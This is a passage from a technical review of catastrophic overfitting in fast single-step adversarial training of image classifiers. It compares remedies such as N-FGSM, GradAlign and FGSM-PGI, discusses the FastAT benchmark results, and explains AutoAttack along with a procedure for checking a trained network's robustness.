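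With this penalty, all three runs stayed stable at 16/255. Random-start FGSM reached 22.70% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 15.70% under AutoAttack. Penalizing the squares of all weights did not prevent collapse, and clipping the outliers prevented it only some of the time. Collapse therefore seems to depend on extreme weights rather than on large weights in general.

The same penalty helped with unlearnable data, which is the best evidence for a connection between the two problems. After ordinary training on images with class-wise perturbations of 6/255, a network classified 10.05% of clean images correctly, compared with 86.48% after training with the penalty. At 8/255, the penalty raised accuracy less, from 9.85% to 46.57%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a network can learn stronger perturbations without outlier weights. If so, a network without outlier weights may still have learned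 the perturbations.

### Losing the features that classes share

Some features help to identify more than one class. Wheels, for example, appear on both cars and trucks. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* measures how much a network relies on such features:

1. For each attacked test image, multiply each output of the second-to-last layer by its weight in the score for the image's true class. This gives the contribution of each feature to that score.
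2. Average these contributions over all images in the class.
3. Compute the cosine between the averages for every pair of classes, and add up the positive values.

The total can range from 0 to 90 for ten classes, counting each pair in both directions. In a single-step run on CIFAR-10, it was highest at the most robust checkpoint and fell to 2.1 after the collapse. In multi-step training at 8/255, it was 25.6 at the best checkpoint and still 9.0 at the end, after robust overfitting had set in.

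The paper concludes that forgetting shared features is an underlying mechanism of catastrophic overfitting. The measurements don't establish this, because the loss of shared features could equally be a result of the collapse. After a collapse, single-step training resembles ordinary training, which also produces networks that use few shared features. The measure is also hard to interpret after a collapse because it uses attacked images, and the network now misclassifies almost all of them. For ordinary networks, which have the same problem, the paper uses clean images instead.

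### Which explanations have passed a test

In all these accounts, a collapsed network replaces hard-to-learn features with something easier to learn. They differ on what that is, and some have stronger evidence than others.

| What the collapsed network relies on | Has it caused a collapse? | Has changing it prevented or reversed one? |
|---|---|---|
| Easy features of the images | Yes, with added patterns | Yes at 8/255, by filtering; no at 16/255 |
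| Label information in the perturbation | Not shown | Removing one channel only delayed the next collapse |
| Class-wide triggers and outlier weights | Not shown | Yes, with penalties added to the loss |
| Fewer features shared between classes | Not shown | Not tested; the evidence is a correlation |

The filtering experiment helps separate the first two accounts. The filter removed fine detail from the images, but FGSM could still add fine detail through its perturbations. Filtering nevertheless prevented collapse at 8/255, which suggests that a readable perturbation is not enough to cause collapse at that budget. Filtering failed at 16/255, where the random-label test also gave its strongest result. Data features may therefore matter more at small budgets and label information more at large ones, but no single experiment has compared them.

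Pan found that the newly collapsed weights had no lower training loss than the robust average, which is a problem for any account in which the network collapses because doing so lowers that loss. The results are easier to explain if the weights drift into the collapsed state first and the network learns to exploit easy features or readable perturbations afterwards. Running the random-label test every few batches through a collapse would check this. Reading the label could be a cause of the collapse if the rate rises above 10% before PGD accuracy falls, but must be a consequence if the rate rises only afterwards.

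## Changes to the training loop that prevent collapse

Some methods change the training loop so that the single-step attack keeps finding damaging perturbations, instead of resetting or repairing the network after collapse has started. Pan and Yao's benchmark includes more than a dozen of these methods. Most alter one part of the FGSM training step: the noise, the loss, the attack's step size, the gradient it follows or its starting point.

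### Wider noise: N-FGSM

The random-start recipe draws noise from within the perturbation budget and clips the result back to the budget. N-FGSM, the method introduced in *Make Some Noise*, uses wider noise and leaves out the clipping:

1. Load the images x and their labels y.
2. Draw each entry of the noise η uniformly between −k and k, where k = 2ε by default.
3. Compute the gradient g of the loss at x + η.
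4. Form the training image x + η + α sign(g), where α = ε by default, and don't clip it back to the budget.
5. Update the weights on this image.

At ε = 8/255, the noise can shift a pixel by up to 16/255 and the attack step adds up to 8/255, so a training image can differ from the original by three times the budget. The root-mean-square change per pixel is

$$\sqrt{\frac{k^2}{3} + \alpha^2},$$

which is about 1.53ε with the default values, compared with 0.89ε for the random-start recipe.

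The method treats the noise as data augmentation, like random cropping, and attacks the noisy image instead of the clean one. Clipping would then undo much of the attack. Suppose the noise has raised a pixel by 2ε. The attack step changes the total increase to 3ε or ε, depending on the gradient, and clipping reduces both to ε, so the gradient has no effect on that pixel. Averaged over the default noise, clipping would halve the difference that the gradient's sign makes to a pixel, from 2ε to ε. In experiments at 8/255, clipping reduced robustness, more so with wider noise.

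Longer attack steps need wider noise. At ε = 8/255, noise of width ε was enough for a step of 1.25ε, but a step of 1.5ε reduced robust accuracy to zero. With noise of width 0.5ε, even the 1.25ε step caused a collapse. A longer step without noise also failed, so large perturbations alone don't protect a network. Noise without an attack gave little robustness at larger budgets. Gaussian noise worked as well as uniform noise of the same standard deviation.

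*Make Some Noise* suggests that strong noise implicitly smooths the loss. Its evidence includes plots of the loss around a test image, which look almost linear after N-FGSM training and badly distorted after a collapse. But the loss would probably look smooth after any run that avoided collapse, whatever prevented it, so the plots don't show how the noise works.

N-FGSM needs no extra passes through the network. Its weakness is that the default settings stop working at some large budgets:

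| Network | Dataset | Budget at which the defaults failed | Setting used instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | SVHN | 12/255 | noise of 3ε |
| WideResNet-28 | CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | noise of 4ε |
| WideResNet-28 | SVHN | 10/255 and 12/255 | attack step of 8/255 |

With PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, N-FGSM did not collapse even at a perturbation radius of 24/255, although clean accuracy fell to about 40% at that radius. In a long training run at 8/255, it showed robust overfitting but no catastrophic overfitting.

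### Penalizing misaligned gradients: GradAlign

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured gradient alignment to study collapse, and their remedy, GradAlign, adds the same quantity to the training loss:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) + \lambda\Big[1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the usual loss on the FGSM image, and the bracket grows as gradient alignment falls. Each update goes as follows:

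1. Compute the gradient at the clean image and use it to build the FGSM perturbation δ.
2. Draw noise η within the budget and compute the gradient at x + η.
3. Compute the cosine between the two gradients.
4. Backpropagate the whole expression to the weights and take an optimizer step.

The last step takes the most computation. Reducing the penalty requires computing how the input gradients would change if the weights changed, which involves second derivatives of the loss with respect to both pixels and weights. Double backpropagation computes these by backpropagating through the first backward pass. Training takes about three times as long as with plain FGSM and uses more memory, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion had to reduce the batch size on ImageNet.

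GradAlign depends only on the directions of the gradients. This suits FGSM, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry. If the gradient at the noisy image were ten times as long as the gradient at the original image but pointed the same way, FGSM would produce the same perturbation from either one, and the penalty would be zero.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared GradAlign, which does not depend on the gradient's length, with two penalties that do. One penalizes the squared length of the gradient, and the other, called CURE, penalizes the squared difference between the gradients at the clean image and at the FGSM image. Both prevented collapse at a perturbation budget of 8/255. At 16/255, results with the gradient-length penalty varied greatly between seeds, while CURE stayed stable but gave less robustness than GradAlign. Between these budgets, CURE's best weight rose from 700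 to 20,000, while GradAlign's rose from 0.2 to 2.

For other budgets on CIFAR-10, they interpolated between those two values on a logarithmic scale. With ε in units of 1/255, this gives

$$\lambda = 0.2 \times 10^{(\varepsilon-8)/8}.$$

At 16/255, any λ from 0.25 to 4 gave close to the best result. With smaller values, training collapsed on some or all seeds, and larger values gradually reduced robustness. The values at 8/255 and 16/255 were chosen on the test set, which makes the reported results slightly optimistic.

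These values don't carry over reliably to other settings. On SVHN, Andriushchenko and Flammarion needed λ = 2.5 at 8/255, more than twelve times the CIFAR-10 value. *Make Some Noise* reports further failures:

- **A longer schedule.** On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, λ = 0.2 did not prevent a collapse, and a search led to 0.632. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had seen no collapse in runs of up to 200 epochs, but with a different learning-rate schedule.
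- **A larger network on CIFAR-100.** WideResNet-28 collapsed at budgets from 6/255 to 12/255. Using the λ recommended for a budget 2/255 larger prevented this.
- **The same network on SVHN.** From 6/255 upwards, some or all runs ended close to a network that gives every image the same label. Raising λ and shortening the attack step did not fix this reliably.

Comparisons that use one λ throughout may therefore underrate GradAlign. Teymourian and colleagues, for instance, kept λ at 0.2 for every network and dataset.

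GradAlign helps only when training would otherwise collapse. On CIFAR-10, adding it to two-step PGD made no improvement at 8/255, but at 16/255 it prevented the collapses that occurred with two-step PGD alone.

### Cheaper ways to keep the loss linear

If a loss is linear between two points, its value anywhere on the line between them is the corresponding weighted average of the values at the ends. ELLE, a method from 2024, turns this into a penalty. It picks two random points a and b within the budget and a random fraction s, and penalizes

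$$\Big[L\big((1-s)a + s\,b\big) - (1-s)\,L(a) - s\,L(b)\Big]^2 .$$

This needs three loss values but no derivative of a gradient, so it avoids double backpropagation. In the worked example, where the loss is 0.5 at both ends and 2.0 in the middle, the penalty at the midpoint would be 1.5², or 2.25.

In Pan and Yao's benchmark, ELLE's accuracy under AutoAttack varied widely across three CIFAR-10 runs at 8/255. It averaged 32.46% with a standard deviation of 25.27 points, which would fit two runs near 47% and one near 3%. Under ten-step PGD the standard deviation was only 3.46 points, so the failed run seems to have masked its gradients well enough to defeat a short attack.

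*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* penalizes the error of the linear approximation that FGSM relies on, and also scales the attack step.

*Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* simplifies GradAlign in two stages. The first stage aligns outputs instead of gradients, by penalizing differences between the network's predictions on two adversarial examples, one built from the clean image and one from a noisy copy. The second stage drops this penalty and trains on both examples with the correct label. Training still avoided collapse, so noise may achieve much of what GradAlign does through an explicit penalty.

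### A separate step length for each image

Kim and colleagues found that collapsed networks are vulnerable partway along the attack direction, so their method also tests smaller perturbations in that direction. It builds a random-start FGSM perturbation, tests the network at several evenly spaced fractions of it, and trains on the smallest fraction that causes a misclassification. If none does, it trains on the full perturbation.

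With three test points, this method needs two more forward passes than FGSM training, or about 1.5 times the computation. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* reports a similar ratio in running times, with 76 minutes for this method and 51 for random-start FGSM.

Kim and colleagues' method weakens the attack on the images that are hardest for the network, because it shrinks the perturbation as soon as a small one succeeds. *Make Some Noise* reports that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 2% with this method at a budget of 16/255, and that doubling the number of test points did not prevent collapse at large budgets. Multiplying each perturbation by a random number between 0 and 1 worked better than searching for the right fraction, and it avoided collapse at every budget tested. Some of the method's benefit may therefore come from varying the perturbation's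 length, regardless of how the length is chosen.

Huang, Fan and colleagues set the step length from the image's gradient. They had found that images with large gradients trigger collapse first, so their method, ATAS, gives those images shorter steps. For image i in epoch j, with gradient g at the starting point,

$$v_i^{\,j} = \beta\, v_i^{\,j-1} + (1-\beta)\,\|g\|_2^2, \qquad \alpha_i^{\,j} = \frac{\gamma}{c + \sqrt{v_i^{\,j}}} .$$

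The first formula keeps a running average of the squared gradient length. The second makes the step size roughly inversely proportional to the gradient length, so if c is small, an image with gradients four times as long gets a step about a quarter as large. The constant c prevents huge steps on images with tiny gradients, and γ sets the overall scale.

A short step from a random point often can't reach the most damaging part of the allowed region. ATAS therefore starts from the perturbation it built for the same image in the previous epoch, so that short steps from successive epochs can add up to a long one. The method needs memory for the stored perturbations but no additional passes, because the attack computes the gradient anyway.

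When Huang, Fan and colleagues added the ATAS step rule to random-start FGSM on a WideResNet-28, the collapse disappeared even though the average step grew from a fixed 8/255 to 10.8/255, so ATAS doesn't work by making the attack weaker on average. They also prove that ATAS converges faster than the same method with a fixed step, but the proof assumes a loss that is convex in the weights and concave in the input, which isn't true of neural networks.

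### Dropping the smallest gradient entries

Small gradient entries contribute little to an FGSM attack, and slight curvature can reverse their signs. ZeroGrad sets a chosen share of each image's gradient entries, those smallest in magnitude, to zero, so the attack step does not change those pixels.

For the three-pixel gradient (0.5, −0.02, 0.1) from the first section, the predicted rise in loss under FGSM is 0.62ε. Leaving the middle pixel unchanged lowers the predicted rise only to 0.60ε, but it cuts the squared length of the perturbation by a third, which makes the linear approximation more accurate.

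Sorting takes almost no compute compared with a pass through the network. Choosing how many entries to drop is harder, because the best share depends on the perturbation budget and the dataset. With the share tuned for each case, ZeroGrad consistently avoided collapse in the tests in *Make Some Noise*, but its networks were much less robust than those from N-FGSM at large perturbation budgets. A related method, MultiGrad, computes gradients at three random points to identify the reliable entries. This doubles the compute needed for FGSM training, and some CIFAR-10 runs still collapsed at 14/255 and 16/255.

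### Starting from earlier perturbations: FGSM-PGI

*Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* starts by examining how often training attacks succeed on CIFAR-10. The success rate dropped sharply at epoch 20 in plain FGSM training and at epoch 74 in FGSM training with a random start, and the models lost their robustness at the same time. In two-step PGD training, some attacks still worked after 110 epochs.

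Two-step PGD amounts to FGSM from a starting point that is already adversarial. Computing that point takes an extra gradient, but the training loop can instead reuse perturbations it has already built for the same images. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (2023) justifies this reuse on the grounds that adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that a perturbation made for one network also fools another. Here the two networks are earlier and later versions of the same model.

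FGSM-PGI comes in three versions, which differ in the perturbation they reuse:

- **FGSM-BP** starts from the perturbations of the previous minibatch, which belong to other images. Wong and colleagues had already tried this in 2020.
- **FGSM-EP** starts from the perturbation that the same image received in the previous epoch.
- **FGSM-MEP** also keeps a running total of each image's gradient signs and uses it to prepare the next starting point.

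For an image with starting point η and running total m, FGSM-MEP works like this:

1. Compute the gradient signs at the starting point: s = sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y)).
2. Build the training perturbation δ by clipping η + αs to the budget.
3. Update the total: replace m with μm + s, where μ = 0.3.
4. Update the weights on x + δ with the loss given below.
5. For the next epoch, replace η with η + α sign(m), clipped to the budget.

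Under these formulas, the running total never has an effect. Every entry of s is +1 or −1 unless the gradient is exactly zero. With μ = 0.3, all earlier signs together contribute at most 0.3 + 0.09 + 0.027 + …, or about 0.43, so they can't outweigh the latest one. The sign of m is therefore always s, the next starting point is δ, and FGSM-MEP is the same method as FGSM-EP. The paper nevertheless reports slightly better results for FGSM-MEP. Either its code differs from its formulas or the difference is due to chance.

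FGSM-EP is in effect a PGD attack that takes one step per epoch while the weights keep changing. On CIFAR-10 with minibatches of 128, about 391 weight updates separate one step on an image from the next, whereas free training takes its steps on an image in consecutive updates.

All three versions use a loss with a consistency term:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) + \lambda\,\big\|f(x+\delta) - f(x+\eta)\big\|_2^2 .$$

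Here f gives the network's outputs, and λ = 10. The second term penalizes changes in those outputs between the start and end of the attack step, which should make the loss smoother there.

An ablation in the same paper tests the two ingredients separately. At 8/255, no version of the method collapsed within 110 epochs when trained without the consistency term. Random-start FGSM ended with almost no robustness without the term but didn't collapse with it. Either ingredient was enough to prevent collapse at this budget, and combining them gave the most robust networks.

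The paper also gives a theoretical argument, but it assumes that an attack step moves the image by a Euclidean distance of at most ε. Changing every input value of a CIFAR-10 image by α moves it by about 55α before clipping, so the evidence for the method is experimental.

Reusing perturbations takes no extra passes, but the consistency term adds one, which lengthened training from 51 to 73 minutes. Memory is a bigger obstacle. Storing one 32-bit number for every input value of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes about 0.6 GB, and FGSM-MEP stores two such numbers. For ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images at 224 × 224 pixels, one set of perturbations would take about 770 GB. The paper therefore used only FGSM-BP on ImageNet. FGSM-BP stayed robust there at 8/255, while random-start FGSM collapsed.

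FGSM-PGI does not prevent collapse at every budget. In the runs by Zhao and colleagues at 16/255, FGSM-MEP lost nearly all its robustness. Pan suggests that the consistency term may be the cause. Its reference point is the start of the attack, which depends on the network's earlier gradients, so the network can lower the penalty by flattening the loss only in the attack's direction. This kind of gradient masking destroyed robustness when Pan anchored a similar penalty at the attack's starting point. Pan's own loss uses the clean image as the reference point instead. The problem doesn't always arise, since FGSM-PGI's results at 8/255 hardly varied between seeds in Pan and Yao's benchmark.

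### Shared starting points and hidden labels

Universal adversarial perturbations are single patterns that fool a network on many different images. FGSM-UAP and two variants start the attack from these patterns. They store only a few patterns instead of one per image, and used hardly more memory than plain FGSM in Pan and Yao's benchmark. However, a shared pattern can't be tailored to each image. None of the three variants showed signs of collapse in the benchmark, but it tested only a budget of 8/255.

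LIET, from 2025, removes label information during training. This should prevent the shortcut that He and colleagues found, in which a collapsed network predicts the label from the perturbation. LIET did not collapse in the benchmark runs, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't confirm it, because changing the attack could also have prevented collapse by keeping the loss smoother.

### Keeping the outputs consistent

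NuAT, GAT and AAER penalize suspicious changes in the network's outputs under attack.

**NuAT** is the source of the nuclear-norm term in Pan's loss:

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda\,\big\|F(X+\Delta) - F(X)\big\|_* .$$

CE is the classification loss, and F(X) and F(X + Δ) contain the outputs for the clean and perturbed batches, with one row per image. For output changes of a given overall size, the nuclear norm is larger when the changes point in different directions. If two images both change by (1, 0), the norm is about 1.41, but if one changes by (1, 0) and the other by (0, 1), the norm is 2. (Pan describes the reverse, saying the penalty discourages changes concentrated in a few directions.) NuAT can mask gradients. On CIFAR-100, one NuAT network in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* had 27.5% accuracy under ten-step PGD but only 11.3% under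 AutoAttack.

Guided adversarial training (**GAT**) adds the squared distance between the model's outputs on the clean and perturbed images to the loss that the attack is designed to increase. The training loss penalizes the same distance.

NuAT and GAT normally start from noise of ±ε/2 per pixel. *Make Some Noise* tested both on CIFAR-10 and found that they collapsed at larger budgets, with NuAT becoming unreliable at 10/255 and GAT at 12/255. Replacing their noise with the stronger noise from N-FGSM prevented collapse up to 16/255. The output penalties therefore work better alongside strong noise than as a substitute for it.

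**AAER** penalizes abnormal adversarial examples, which are perturbed images on which the attack has lowered the loss instead of raising it. These become common as a network collapses. The penalty uses outputs that training already computes, so it adds almost no time. However, AAER can respond only after the attack has begun to fail on some images, so it relies on catching the failure while it is still rare.

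### Bounding the worst case instead of searching for it

All these methods still estimate the worst case by attacking the network. An attack can only show that the loss reaches at least a certain value, so training on it minimizes a lower bound. Certified training, developed to produce networks whose robustness a program can prove, minimizes an upper bound:

$$L_{\text{attack}} \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;\le\; L_{\text{bound}} .$$

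In catastrophic overfitting, the left-hand side becomes small while the maximum stays large. This can't happen with the right-hand side, because making it small forces the maximum to be small too.

De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, used the cheapest such bound, interval bound propagation (IBP). It tracks a range for every number in the network, starting with each pixel value plus or minus ε. If the inputs to a layer with weights W and biases b have midpoints c and half-widths r, the outputs have

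$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r ,$$

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU is then applied to both ends of each range. At the last layer, the ranges show by how much the correct class is guaranteed to lead each other class, and putting these worst-case leads into the classification loss gives the upper bound.

If a unit computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1, with x₁ = 0.5 ± 0.1 and x₂ = 0.2 ± 0.1, its output range has a midpoint of 1.4 and a half-width of 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, so the output must lie between 0.9 and 1.9.

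The bound is often very loose because IBP doesn't track how values are related. If two units output the same x between 0 and 1, their difference is always zero, but IBP gives a range of −1 to 1. This error accumulates over the layers, and networks trained on the IBP loss alone lose a lot of clean accuracy.

A compromise called Exp-IBP multiplies the two losses:

$$L_{\text{attack}}^{\,1-a}\; L_{\text{bound}}^{\,a}, \qquad 0 \le a \le 1 .$$

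Setting a = 0 gives ordinary adversarial training, and a = 1 gives pure interval bound propagation (IBP) training. If the attack loss is 1 and the IBP bound is 100, a = 0.1 gives a combined loss of about 1.6, so even a very loose bound need not dominate.

De Palma and colleagues compared the IBP losses of networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different attacks. As the perturbation budget grew, the loss fell for five-step and ten-step PGD but rose for N-FGSM. The N-FGSM loss also varied widely between runs because N-FGSM was prone to collapse. Exp-IBP, once tuned for robustness against attacks, prevented catastrophic overfitting in common single-step settings, and in a few of them it matched or beat five-step PGD training. It did relatively better with shallower networks and longer schedules. In that setup, pure IBP training outperformed ten-step PGD at large budgets on CIFAR-10.

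The bound adds considerable computation because each layer must process both midpoints and half-widths. De Palma and colleagues therefore propose ForwAbs, a substitute that takes a single evaluation of the network and can also prevent collapse. For the sake of accuracy, both methods give up the guarantee that a low training loss proves the network is robust, since one uses the bound as only part of the loss and the other replaces it with a rough substitute.

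### Time and memory

Pan and Yao's benchmark timed most of these methods on the same network. The table gives their CIFAR-10 training times as multiples of random-start FGSM, which took 1,902 seconds for 100 epochs.

| Method | What it changes | Relative time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM | – | 1.00 | 1.39 GB |
| N-FGSM | noise | 1.02 | 1.39 GB |
| AAER, with N-FGSM | loss | 0.98 | 1.39 GB |
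| FGSM-UAP | starting point | 1.34 | 1.40 GB |
| LIET | label information | 1.37 | 1.40 GB |
| FGSM-PGI | starting point and loss | 1.39 | 2.54 GB |
| GAT | attack and loss | 1.51 | 1.90 GB |
| NuAT | loss | 1.54 | 1.90 GB |
| ELLE | loss | 1.55 | 2.50 GB |
| GradAlign | loss | 2.95 | 2.01 GB |

Differences of a few percent in training time mean little, since plain FGSM took 5% longer than random-start FGSM despite doing slightly less work. Relative times also depend on the code. NuAT and GAT took more than twice as long as random-start FGSM in the 2022 experiments with FGSM-PGI, and GradAlign took 3.5 times as long.

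### What the successful remedies share

The remedies that work keep the gradient at the start of the attack informative about the loss at the end. Some, such as GradAlign and the consistency penalties, do this by smoothing the loss between the two points. ATAS and ZeroGrad instead adjust the step so that it relies less on the linear approximation where that is likely to be poor. Smoothing seems to matter more as the perturbation budget grows, because an attack that avoids every unreliable region eventually becomes too weak to train against.

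In experiments on a simple network, Sivashankar (2021) found in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* that high local linearity might be enough to prevent collapse but wasn't necessary. This makes sense because FGSM needs only the signs of the gradient entries to stay correct. If the loss rises steadily but unevenly up to the edge of the budget, FGSM can still find its maximum even though the loss isn't linear.

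Most of the remedies also have a parameter that controls their strength, such as the width of the noise in N-FGSM or the weight of the penalty in GradAlign. A value that works at a budget of 8/255 may be too weak at a larger budget, on another dataset or in a bigger network, and many of the reported failures occurred when researchers kept the default. Pan observes that after each new fix the failure has reappeared in a different form. These methods are therefore likely to need retuning in a new setting.

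## Choosing a remedy and checking an image classifier

The papers that introduced these remedies used different networks and training schedules, so nobody can rank the methods by their published scores. In April 2026, Pan and Yao released the FastAT Benchmark to remove those differences.

### The FastAT Benchmark

Pan and Yao reimplemented 19 fast training methods and two versions of multi-step PGD training in one codebase. They trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, with three random seeds per method. Every run lasted 100 epochs at ε = 8/255 with the same optimizer, learning-rate schedule and batch size. The network was a ResNet-18 for the two CIFAR datasets and the closely related PreActResNet-18 for Tiny-ImageNet.

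They also banned extra training images. On RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust classifiers, some leading entries were trained on hundreds of millions of generated images, so a high rank there may have little to do with the training method.

The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack and training time for some of the methods. SSAT is the benchmark's name for the method by Kim and colleagues that tests several step lengths on each image. FGSM-RS-CS is a random-start variant designed to converge more smoothly.

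| Method | CIFAR-10 | Time (s) | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, averaged weights | 50.49% | 7,027 | 26.90% | 19.77% | 28,573 |
| PGD, no averaging | 44.33% | 6,954 | 21.44% | 17.04% | 28,575 |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 2,937 | 14.41% | 10.20% | 15,309 |
| LIET | 49.99% | 2,605 | 26.64% | 19.88% | 11,463 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% | 2,647 | 26.29% | 19.55% | 11,200 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.64% | 1,824 | 26.20% | 18.74% | 10,000 |
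| GradAlign | 47.99% | 5,612 | 25.37% | 17.87% | 35,944 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 1,941 | 24.86% | 18.79% | 8,163 |
| SSAT | 38.33% | 2,121 | 18.83% | 11.94% | 9,459 |
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% | 1,996 | 16.62% | 14.87% | 8,109 |
| ELLE | 32.46% | 2,943 | 21.21% | 18.81% | 19,270 |

NuAT, LIET and FGSM-PGI are all good choices on CIFAR-10. NuAT comes within 0.4 points of averaged PGD training and takes 42% as long. LIET and FGSM-PGI trail NuAT by about as much as results vary between seeds.

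NuAT falls below plain FGSM on both of the harder datasets, possibly because its penalty is too strong. Pan found that a method containing the same nuclear-norm term scored 11.20% on CIFAR-100 with a weight of 4 and 26.10% with a weight of 1. On Tiny-ImageNet, GradAlign takes longer than averaged PGD training and gives less robustness, so there is no reason to use it there. LIET stays within half a point of averaged PGD training on all three datasets.

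Accuracy on unaltered images, or clean accuracy, also matters, but the table doesn't include it. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy is 50.47% for LIET and 56.61% for FGSM-PGI, so FGSM-PGI is six points more accurate on clean images and a third of a point less robust. FGSM-PGI also needs far more memory: 18.57 GB on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 4.61 GB for LIET. GAT has even higher clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, at 65.52%, but its accuracy under AutoAttack is only 22.06%.

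For a new dataset at 8/255, N-FGSM is a sensible method to try first, since it takes about as long as plain FGSM and changes only the noise and the clipping. If it does not work well enough, LIET or FGSM-PGI is worth the extra time.

### Reading the scores critically

Much of the fast methods' apparent lead over multi-step training comes from weight averaging. On CIFAR-10, 15 of the 19 fast methods beat PGD training without averaging, but none beats PGD training that uses it. Pan and Yao say they applied averaging to every method, so the averaged PGD run is the fair comparison. They do not report scores for the fast methods without averaging, so it is unclear how much each one gained from it.

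Scoring each run at its best checkpoint also hides collapses. Plain FGSM looks mediocre but dependable on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of only 0.30 points, although all of Pan's reruns collapsed. Its clean accuracy of 69.17%, the lowest of any method on CIFAR-10, is consistent with a network saved early in training. Someone who trained for the full 100 epochs and kept the final weights would probably have a network with no robustness.

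Pan and Yao also helped develop LIET, which performs very well here. That is no reason to dismiss its scores, and the code is public, but a rerun by another group would be useful.

Finally, the benchmark covers one perturbation budget and two small, similar networks. Earlier sections described remedies that worked at 8/255 but failed at 16/255, or that failed on a wider network, and you can't predict either kind of failure from these scores.

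### How AutoAttack works

AutoAttack runs four attacks on each image and counts the image as robust only if all of them fail. Croce and Hein fixed every setting in advance, so a tester can't weaken the test by choosing poor ones.

Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and a poor choice can make it miss adversarial examples. Auto-PGD starts with a step of 2ε, long enough to cross a pixel's whole allowed range, and checks its progress at set points, which in a 100-step attack are steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous check raised the loss, or if the best loss hasn't improved since that check and the step size wasn't halved then. After each halving it restarts from the best point so far, so the shorter steps refine the best result of the earlier, wider search.

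The first version of Auto-PGD climbs the usual classification loss. The second uses a loss called the difference of logits ratio:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}} .$$

Here z contains the network's output scores, z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the scores are 10, 7 and 4 and the first class is correct, the loss is −3/6 = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 leaves the loss at −0.5, so scaling up the scores can't mask the gradient as it can with the usual loss. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss, which pushes the image towards one wrong class at a time. It tries the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, which are all the wrong classes in CIFAR-10.

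The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, again for nine target classes. Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that bring the network closer to an error. It uses only the output scores, so misleading gradients don't affect it. Together the attacks use up to 1,900 gradient-based steps and 5,000 queries per image, compared with 50 steps for PGD-50.

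Using several different attacks is worth the extra computation because any single attack can greatly overestimate a model's robustness. In Croce and Hein's tests, one CIFAR-10 defence kept 89.48% accuracy under Auto-PGD with the usual loss but 0.00% under the targeted version. Another kept 79.28% under FAB but 20.44% under Square Attack.

They also retested the published networks from the two best-known fast methods, which had looked equally robust under PGD. The robust accuracy of Wong and colleagues' random-start FGSM network dropped from a reported 46.06% to 43.21%, and that of Shafahi and colleagues' free-training network dropped from 46.19% to 41.47%.

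Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum, and researchers still use it that way. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites a 2019 checklist in which Carlini and colleagues ask for varied attacks, proof that each attack has converged, and adaptive attacks. AutoAttack is good for the first two, but it is a fixed set of attacks, so it can't supply adaptive attacks, which a tester designs against a particular defence.

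### A checking procedure

The cheap tests come first, since a network that fails one of them needs no further testing.

1. **Measure clean accuracy** and compare it with that of a multi-step network of the same size. A much higher figure is a warning sign. A normal figure settles nothing.
2. **Run FGSM and PGD-50 on the same images.** FGSM accuracy should be slightly higher. If it is far higher, or exceeds clean accuracy, the network has probably collapsed.
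3. **Run AutoAttack**, ideally on the whole test set, and compare the result with PGD-50.
4. **Repeat the training with several seeds**, and report the worst run as well as the average.
5. **Train and test at a larger ε** to find out how close the method is to failing.

Trying several FGSM step lengths in step 2 helps because accuracy falls steadily as the step grows in a healthy network, but fell and then rose again in the collapsed network that Teymourian and colleagues examined. All the lengths use the same gradient, so each extra one takes only one forward pass. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) cites an earlier finding that single-step training on ImageNet also made networks robust to other single-step attacks, so a different single-step attack can't replace PGD.

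PGD-10 alone is too weak to detect collapse reliably. One of Pan's collapsed networks kept 43.2% accuracy under PGD-10 on validation images, close to a healthy score, but only 7.5% under AutoAttack. Two other measurements revealed the collapse: its FGSM accuracy was 74.0%, and the cosine between its FGSM and PGD directions was 0.055, when about 0.8 is normal. Pan suggests multiplying the validation score by this cosine when choosing a checkpoint, which would lower this network's score from 43.2 to 2.4.

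The benchmark shows what gap to expect in step 3. On CIFAR-10, 19 of the 21 methods had accuracy 2.0 to 6.3 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-50. A sample of about 1,000 images is enough to reveal a much larger gap, though not to separate two methods half a point apart. It can also help to check which images survive the attack. In Pan's comparison, these were largely the same across healthy networks, with an average rank correlation of 0.82, but a collapsed network's correlation was only 0.39.

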